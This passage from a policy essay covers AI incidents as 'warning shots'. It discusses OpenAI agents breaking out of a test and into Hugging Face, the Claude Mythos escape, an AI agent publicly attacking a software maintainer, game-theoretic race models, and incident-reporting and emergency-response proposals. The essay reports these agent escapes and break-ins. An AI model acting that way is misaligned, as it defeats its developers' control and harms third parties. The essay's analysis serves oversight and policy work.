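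Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but defenders do need good tools. The argument is weaker as a case for building ever more capable models. Defenders could use existing models while companies delay the next ones, or companies could give new models to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The main disagreement is about whether a delay would hold back attackers too. If criminals will soon have much better open-weight models whatever American companies do, a pause could leave defenders behind.

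An incident without a human attacker can also increase demand for AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). His company's trouble with closed models gave him a good reason to call for this. If AI defences visibly fail to keep up with continued attacks, people could eventually turn against using AI for defence.

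### What a weak system's failure can teach

*Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development. The article argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people might learn little from it about superintelligence.

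Companies could even use such a disaster to justify building more capable AI. In the supplement's example, a terrorist tricks a model into helping make a biological weapon, and the developer argues that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

The supplement contrasts AI with spaceflight. In 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory AI audits, says in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

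However, investigators can learn a lot from an incident without understanding how the model works internally. METR used what OpenAI's agents did and wrote to reconstruct how they had cooperated. The breach also revealed human failures. OpenAI's barriers did not hold, and the company took a week after the attack ended to conclude that its agents were probably responsible.

A barrier that fails to contain today's agents will probably fail to contain more capable ones. If OpenAI repairs the barrier and it then holds against today's agents, that is much weaker evidence that it will contain the next generation. An incident can therefore give people good reason to distrust a developer's precautions, and a successful repair shouldn't fully restore their trust.

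The supplement also questions whether people respond sensibly to shocks. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts had warned about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on such research, although scientists could not rule out that it began with a laboratory leak. The supplement concedes that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, and compares this to the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with those attacks, but some American officials already wanted to remove it. The example should worry people who hope for a warning shot as much as it encourages them, because a shock can just as easily help advocates of a bad policy.

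### Confidence after a near miss

People who see AI agents escape without doing serious harm may conclude that escapes are harmless, and this is partly reasonable. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that one escape in ten causes a catastrophe or that one in a hundred does. If ten escapes then cause no catastrophe, she should lower her probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 28%.

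Each escape seems less dangerous than she feared, but the overall risk may still be higher because she expects many more of them. If she had expected one escape a year, she would have put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 5.5%. If she now expects ten more escapes next year, she should put it at about 25%.

This calculation also assumes that the agents stay the same. If next year's agents are much more capable, ten harmless escapes by this year's agents are weak evidence that the next ten will be harmless.

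OpenAI has not obviously grown complacent, since it widened its pause in September after an incident with no known victim. But it had ended its August pause only weeks earlier, and it has a strong commercial reason to treat the next fix as sufficient.

### A model of the race

A more theoretical argument comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy AGI (roughly human-level AI). The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

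- *V* is the value of safe AGI.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *D* is the damage each player suffers if it is not.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize.

leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both payoffs include the same expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, so subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. A player who expects the rival to deploy anyway will therefore ignore the size of the disaster when deciding whether to go first.

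For example, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader spends 10 to deploy it and wins a prize worth 25 if it is safe, while the follower gets nothing. If it causes a disaster, each player loses 100. The leader then expects to lose 10 (20 − 20 − 10) and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player would rather deploy first at a loss than let the rival deploy.

Suppose a warning shot convinces both players that a disaster would mean a loss of 200. Both payoffs fall by 20, so going first is still better by 10. The table adds two policies that would change the decision.

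| Situation | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from letting the rival go first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs each player 100 | −10 | −20 | Deploy |
| Disaster costs each player 200 | −30 | −40 | Deploy |
| Disaster costs 200, and the leader owes another 100 if its AGI is unsafe | −50 | −40 | Wait |
| Disaster costs 200, and an agreement gives the follower 40% of the prize | −38 | −32 | Wait |

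Liability works because only the leader pays it, so it doesn't cancel out. Sharing the prize reduces the loss from coming second. Tan concludes that a warning shot will not stop the race by itself but could help if it led governments to adopt measures like these.

The liability has to be 2*D* for the leader to hold off deploying until doing so would benefit the two players together, because each player would suffer *D*. Tan admits that nobody could set aside twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that smaller amounts would still discourage deployment. Under the proposed system, a developer that deploys without a safety certificate would lose its deposit whether or not a disaster follows. In the equation for liability, the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. A certain loss deters more than a possible loss of the same size, so the deposit could be much smaller than the liability.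 In the first row of the table, a certain loss of 40 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of having to pay 200.

### The assumptions behind the race model

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. If neither player deploys, each would naturally get a payoff of zero, which is better than anything in the table. A player who trusted the rival to wait would then wait too, getting zero rather than −10.

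Trust would also make the size of the disaster matter again. Suppose the prize is worth 45 and the other numbers are unchanged. If a disaster means a loss of 100, a country gains 6 by deploying even when its rival would have waited. If the loss is 200, the country is worse off by 14. A warning shot could therefore make both countries want to keep an agreement they would previously have broken, though they would still need a way to verify it.

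A 2025 RAND study reached a similar result, finding that mutual restraint can become stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that RAND's players are deciding whether to start a race, while the players in this model are already in one. Which model fits better depends on whether governments can still persuade each other that they would stop.

A warning shot could also change *π*, the estimated chance that AGI is safe, and *π* does not cancel out. In the original example, players would prefer to let the rival go first if they lowered *π* from 80% to 35%, but not if they lowered it only to 60%. An unauthorised attack by AI agents provides at least as much evidence about whether developers can control AI as about how much damage a disaster would do, so Tan's conclusion may be too pessimistic about this kind of incident.

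If the players are overconfident, a warning shot would speed up the race instead. If each player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first seems to protect the world from the rival's mistakes. This adds 5 to the advantage of leading when a disaster counts as a loss of 100, and 10 when it counts as a loss of 200.

The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts both players equally. These assumptions suit a contest between states over technology that could end in human extinction better than they suit ordinary cyber incidents. Several companies sell competing AI models, and after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI faced most of the investigations. A company can therefore have selfish reasons to prevent an incident even if it would race its rivals towards AGI.

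Liability would strengthen those reasons. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley asked at a hearing on 30 September why developers should not have to pay when their systems cause damage. A day earlier, a legal group had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, seeking no money but asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Even if courts made developers pay for such break-ins, the damages for one not known to have done much harm would be tiny compared with the profits a company expects from advanced AI.

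### Measures that serve both purposes

Better security could make loss of control less dangerous even if nobody adopts it for that reason. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might try to steal money, take over computers or copy itself somewhere they can't reach. Each of these is harder when fewer machines have known flaws.

Protecting the models themselves is particularly useful. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks China's government may already be stealing American companies' model weights, the parameters that make a model work. Security that stops a spy from copying the weights could also stop an AI agent from sending them elsewhere, and it would keep the most capable models away from people who might run them without safeguards.

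The benefits of hardening computer systems shrink as AI improves, because a sufficiently capable AI could find flaws that defenders had missed or persuade a person to let it in. Hardening is most valuable against agents like those of July 2026, which can do damage but still depend on ordinary weaknesses. It may give people more time to make advanced AI safe, provided they don't treat the extra time as proof that they have already done so.

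Testing can help with both cyberattacks and the risk from advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, used simulations to measure what a criminal could do with GPT-6 Astra and how reliably the model stayed within its limits.

Rules for reporting cyberattacks are harder to apply to the risk from advanced AI. America's 2022 law requires reports from victims in critical industries, so it would not reveal an escape like that of Claude Mythos, which had no known outside victim. To learn about loss of control, governments need AI developers to report incidents, including those that happen during tests and hurt nobody.

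### July 2026 as a test

The Hugging Face breach was a favourable test of the hope that a cyber incident will draw attention to loss of control, because it had no human attacker and the AI's developer was a well-known American company. Many politicians did see it as a loss of control. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes their inquiries as a sign of growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control. The 30 September hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which refers to both the danger and the more familiar remedy of better security.

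The closest legislative response was the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require developers of some frontier models to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

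The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, although Reason reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident. The sponsors did not get the idea from the breach, but it gave them a much better moment to introduce the bill. Earlier cyber incidents also created openings for proposals that had already been prepared.

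The bill might not apply to the Hugging Face attack, the breach that brought it attention. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. If the exclusion stays, a developer might not have to report the kind of incident that alarmed Congress.

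Other proposals come closer to constraining development. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes ideas ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits when companies use AI to help build more capable AI. These audits would examine the process that could make AI systems hard to control, though they wouldn't limit what a company may build.

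By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills. The breach had led politicians to discuss loss of control and contributed to temporary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not produced a lasting restriction on development. This was still a stronger reaction than the "collective shrug" that If Anyone Builds It described in response to earlier warning signs in 2025. A destructive attack by criminals or a foreign state would put much more pressure on governments to act but give them less reason to act against loss of control, so the reaction to the breach is a poor guide to what would follow such an attack.

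### Responses that could increase the danger

Companies may become more secretive after an incident. They have a reason to report as little as possible because they may face investigations, lawsuits and lost customers, and CNA found that companies often took weeks or months to disclose escapes. Liability could make this worse unless hiding an incident costs a company more than reporting it. Governments can also keep incidents secret for security reasons, which would prevent other developers from learning how to avoid them.

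An attack blamed on China could speed up AI development. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing development would give China the lead. If an attack leads the US and China each to think that it alone can be trusted with advanced AI, both will want to build it first. More funding for defensive AI could also speed up development if companies use the money to train more capable general-purpose models.

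Retaliation would be more immediately dangerous. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known at first whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed a week to reach a conclusion. If the agents had instead shut down a Chinese hospital or power station, China's government might have spent that week deciding how to respond to an apparent American attack. People support retaliation more strongly when a cyberattack kills, so leaders would be under the most pressure to retaliate after a deadly attack, when a mistake would have the worst consequences.

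Governments may also write rules that would have prevented the last attack but would prevent few others. A rule about the software OpenAI's agents exploited would not stop an agent that deceives an employee, and a rule about test environments would not cover agents in companies' everyday work. Adam Thierer, a critic of the Kill Switch Act, warns in Reason that mandatory standards can create "a false baseline of safety" if companies meet them and do no more. That is a reason to update standards as models improve, but it is a weak argument against having them, because companies can also settle for a low level of safety without a law.

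## What could be prepared before a larger incident?

Congress took ten months to pass a new law after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and a policy window can close long before that. A measure therefore has a better chance if somebody has already drafted it and chosen an agency to run it. In November 2026, the White House task force was still discussing reporting standards for AI developers, but outside researchers had worked out several schemes in more detail.

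### Safety claims and a 24-hour deadline

One scheme comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. It has three phases:

1. **Preparation:** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case". This document argues, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case is a reportable incident.
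2. **Rapid response:** The developer tells a government agency at once, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
3. **Hardening:** The agency investigates the cause. It can then order all relevant developers to change their safety and security procedures, including those that had no part in the incident.

A case supports each broad claim with narrower ones. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help people with no security training find vulnerabilities, and cite an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it. If a novice then used the model to attack an electricity substation, the developer would have to report the attack.

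Ortega prefers this definition to the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff who discover an attack on a water plant may have no water engineer on call to tell them whether serious harm is plausible. Under Ortega's scheme, the developer does much of that thinking before release. But Ortega doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, so staff would still have to use some judgement.

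Ortega follows an imaginary incident through the three phases. In its case, the developer admits that its model could help with a cyberattack, but claims that safeguards reliably prevent such use. After release, the developer finds that somebody has used the model to prepare deceptive messages for employees of the electricity grid. This use weakens the claim about safeguards, so it counts as an incident.

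Six hours later, the developer phones the agency's emergency line, describes the attack and the steps it has taken to block the attacker, and shares what it knows about the attacker's identity. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet gone ahead, and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement.

Twenty days after the report, with the immediate danger over, the agency investigates. It obtains the full record of the attacker's exchanges with the model and works out why the safeguards failed. It then orders developers that had overlooked deceptive messages to add them to their cases. Developers must also test future models on examples based on the incident.

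Conditions in the story favor the scheme, because the developer spots the misuse before it does any damage and quickly learns who is behind it. Anthropic did spot the GTG-1002 spying campaign, but senators later had to ask when the company had told the government. A 24-hour rule would have settled that question. The rule would help much less with open-weight models, because developers can't monitor their use, and Ortega leaves open whether and how the scheme would cover them.

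### Precedents in aviation, nuclear power and biology

Ortega's main argument for the scheme is that the United States already has similar ones for other activities that could kill thousands of people quickly. These schemes all require reports of some events that hurt nobody.

| Field | Example of a reportable event | Deadline | Who investigates and changes the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Fire during a flight | Immediately | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes rules |
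| Nuclear power | A fault that could have disabled a backup safety system | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both |
| Life sciences | An organism escapes containment in a laboratory | 24 hours | Federal inspectors can visit some laboratories without warning |
| Ortega's AI scheme | Evidence against a safety claim | 24 hours | One agency does both |

In 2024, a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down. Reports like this can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm, but changing the rules may still take years. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980.

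These precedents show that companies can operate under strict reporting duties, but they are weaker support for Ortega's definition of an incident. A pilot can recognise a fire without referring to the airline's own documents, whereas under Ortega's definition an AI developer would have to compare each event with claims it had chosen itself. The developer could then reduce what it has to report by making fewer or weaker claims.

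Ortega acknowledges this problem and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The agency could require broad claims, such as that the model "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". If a novice then used the model to spread malicious software, the developer would have to report it even if its case never mentioned such software. This would probably work for obvious misuse. In less obvious cases, staff would have to decide what "unacceptable" means, which poses much of the same difficulty as the OECD's definition.

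### When to involve other countries

A national agency that learns of an incident also has to decide whether to involve other governments. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision. There are three possible results: "escalate", which mobilises an international response; "alert", which gives other countries information or support; or no action.

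Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm:

- An AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody takes the weights of a model that would greatly help people misuse AI, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

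In a larger incident, there may be little time to prevent severe and irreversible harm. Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer can detect the theft but may never find out what the thief did with the weights.

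For other events, the main threshold is the severity of harm. Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale and escalate any incident that reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in at least one category, such as physical harm or financial loss. This threshold falls between the EU AI Act's, which is often just "serious", and SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

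Assessors also add up the harm from small incidents that have the same root cause and happen close together. The time limit is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 days if they involve similar uses or victims, and 90 days if different models independently behave in the same way.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents. The result was escalation for five, including GTG-1002, an alert for two and no action for three. One alert concerned an exposed database that researchers found in January 2026. It belonged to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and contained about 1.5 million access tokens. The other concerned an AI coding agent that, in February 2026, publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is unclear who could have reported that incident under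 a law aimed at developers.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The paper appeared three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the breach is a useful test of criteria that were not written to fit it. The answers below are one reading of the public facts.

| Criterion | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, though OpenAI did not conclude this until 20 July |
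| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, because the criteria exclude no field |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | Probably loss of control |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Probably, but Anthropic had not yet disclosed its similar break-ins |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| 6. Does stopping its spread require other countries? | No sign of this after the attack ended on 13 July |
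| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | None known |
| 8. Was it a near miss that other developers' systems could repeat? | Yes, if the attack could have caused severe harm |

The result depends on the third criterion. During the attack, OpenAI did not know that the agents had escaped, so it could not have confirmed that it controlled them, which points to escalation. By 20 July, OpenAI might have argued that it had regained control, and the breach would then probably have led only to an alert under the eighth criterion.

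The fourth criterion would have been hard for OpenAI to apply by itself. OpenAI couldn't count incidents that Anthropic had not disclosed, and the Mythos escape disclosed in April may have happened too early for the 90-day limit. Gomez and colleagues expect such comparisons to need a central body that receives reports from many companies.

If Ortega's deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, its effects and the company's response to a US agency by 21 July. OpenAI told the public that same day, so the deadline would have saved almost no time. The longer delay was the week OpenAI took to connect the attack with its own agents, and Ortega's proposal does not cover how actively developers should look for incidents. The proposal also applies only to publicly released systems, which would exclude one of the models involved, though Ortega notes that developers could in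 principle write safety cases for internal use as well.

Letting victims report incidents might have helped more. On 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, an agency could have asked every major AI developer to check whether its agents were responsible, and perhaps identified the developer up to four days sooner. Ortega mentions that customers and other companies may also need a way to report incidents.

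It is less clear which foreign governments would have heard about the breach, and how. Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for when to escalate but leave the choice of institutions to later work. A government that adopted the criteria would still need to agree with others on whom to contact.

### Emergency plans

A report is most useful if the people who receive it can act on it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat an emergency response plan as one of the most important open questions in AI governance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants countries to be able to halt frontier AI development together. Many of their questions would matter to people who don't share that goal:

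- How could governments shut down a capable AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers?
- If a data centre has to be switched off, are there several independent ways to do it?
- Could the US president halt AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers?
- Who would give the order, and who would carry it out?

Gomez and colleagues' method for judging irreversible harm suggests an order for such a plan. The first step is to stop the harm, which people can usually assess within hours. The second is to regain control of the AI system, which may take days or weeks. This is a separate step because agents can stop attacking while their developer still cannot direct them or switch them off. Only after both steps can engineers restore the affected technology and governments repair wider damage, such as lost public trust.

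A slow chain of command could make the first step impossible. Ortega notes that the FAA closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. By contrast, Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island. Preparation doesn't fully explain the difference, because the danger in 2001 was much more obvious. But software can spread in minutes, and Gomez and colleagues point out that when harm spreads faster than officials can act, containment depends on automatic mechanisms set up beforehand.

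Barnett and Scher also want a plan for the aftermath, so that governments adopt robust solutions and not "shallow, local patches". After the Hugging Face breach, for instance, OpenAI could repair the barrier that failed, but a more robust response would also include checking other developers' test environments.

Rehearsals are probably the cheapest preparation to start with. Officials and companies could practice responding to an imaginary AI escape, without waiting for Congress, to find out whose phone number is missing or who lacks the authority to act.

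### Independent investigators

Ortega's agency would investigate incidents and write the resulting rules, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Separating these jobs would be particularly useful for AI if the agency also reviewed safety cases before release, because it might otherwise have to investigate a failure in a case it had accepted.

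Investigators also need access to evidence. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, is a private organisation with no power to demand a company's records. NTSB investigators can examine flight and maintenance logs and interview staff. Ortega would give AI investigators similar powers to examine documents and test results, along with extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings. Ortega does not address whether the agency would have the staff it needs to use that access.

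A new board would also need protection from politics. If Congress established it by law, it would be harder to dismiss in the middle of an inquiry than the Cyber Safety Review Board was.

### AI as critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, wants the president to add AI to the 16 sectors that the federal government already designates as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the AI sector as model developers, specialised data centres, the makers of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It applies four tests from CISA:

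1. The sector's parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting them would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health and safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions don't manage the risks adequately.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI argues that AI qualifies because so many services depend on a few models. On the third test, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for data centres, noting that no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on them.

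Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give it a lead agency and bring it under the 2022 incident-reporting law. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that companies in designated sectors can also get federal help, often free, such as threat intelligence and support after an attack. One of the ARI report's authors told Johnson that CISA should lead because it already manages eight sectors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over jurisdiction. He noted that the space and cloud computing industries have also requested designation.

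This proposal would protect AI companies more than it would protect other people from their systems. Hugging Face would probably count as part of the sector and, as a victim, have to report the attack, but OpenAI might not have to report what its agents did.

ARI also recommends stronger security for data centres, which could make models harder to steal, and faster permits for new AI infrastructure, which could help companies build more capable models sooner. Together, these measures could increase or reduce the risk of loss of control.

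### Liability, secrecy and false alarms

A company may fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers often see a hazard first but have the least incentive to report it, so reporting has to be mandatory. One precedent they cite is aviation's no-blame principle, under which investigators look for causes without assigning fault. Lawmakers could follow this principle by keeping the report itself out of court while letting victims sue on other evidence. If they protected the company from all claims about the incident, it could escape liability by reporting.

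Reports could also help attackers by revealing weaknesses. Under Ortega's proposal, developers would report to an agency rather than the public, which reduces this danger, and the agency could get other developers to fix the same weakness. But spies could still steal the reports. They have repeatedly broken into US agencies, and a collection of reports on weak safeguards would be an attractive target.

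False alarms are harder to avoid. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the process, but waiting can let harm spread. They propose keeping an uncertain case open while assessors gather evidence, and assuming the worst about irreversible harm until assessors know more.

The evidence required should also depend on the cost of responding. If acting on a real warning would prevent $100 million of damage, a $100,000 investigation is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. Shutting down a widely used model at a cost of $50 million is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. A government can afford more mistaken investigations than mistaken shutdowns, so it should require less evidence to investigate.

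Rules written for one kind of incident may still not cover the next. Both proposals allow for revision: Ortega's proposed agency can require new safety claims after an incident, and Gomez and colleagues expect governments to update the list of immediate triggers as AI changes. But revision works only if somebody reports the unfamiliar event. In the Moltbook case, the company running the platform, rather than a model developer, held the relevant data, so a reporting duty limited to developers would not have applied.
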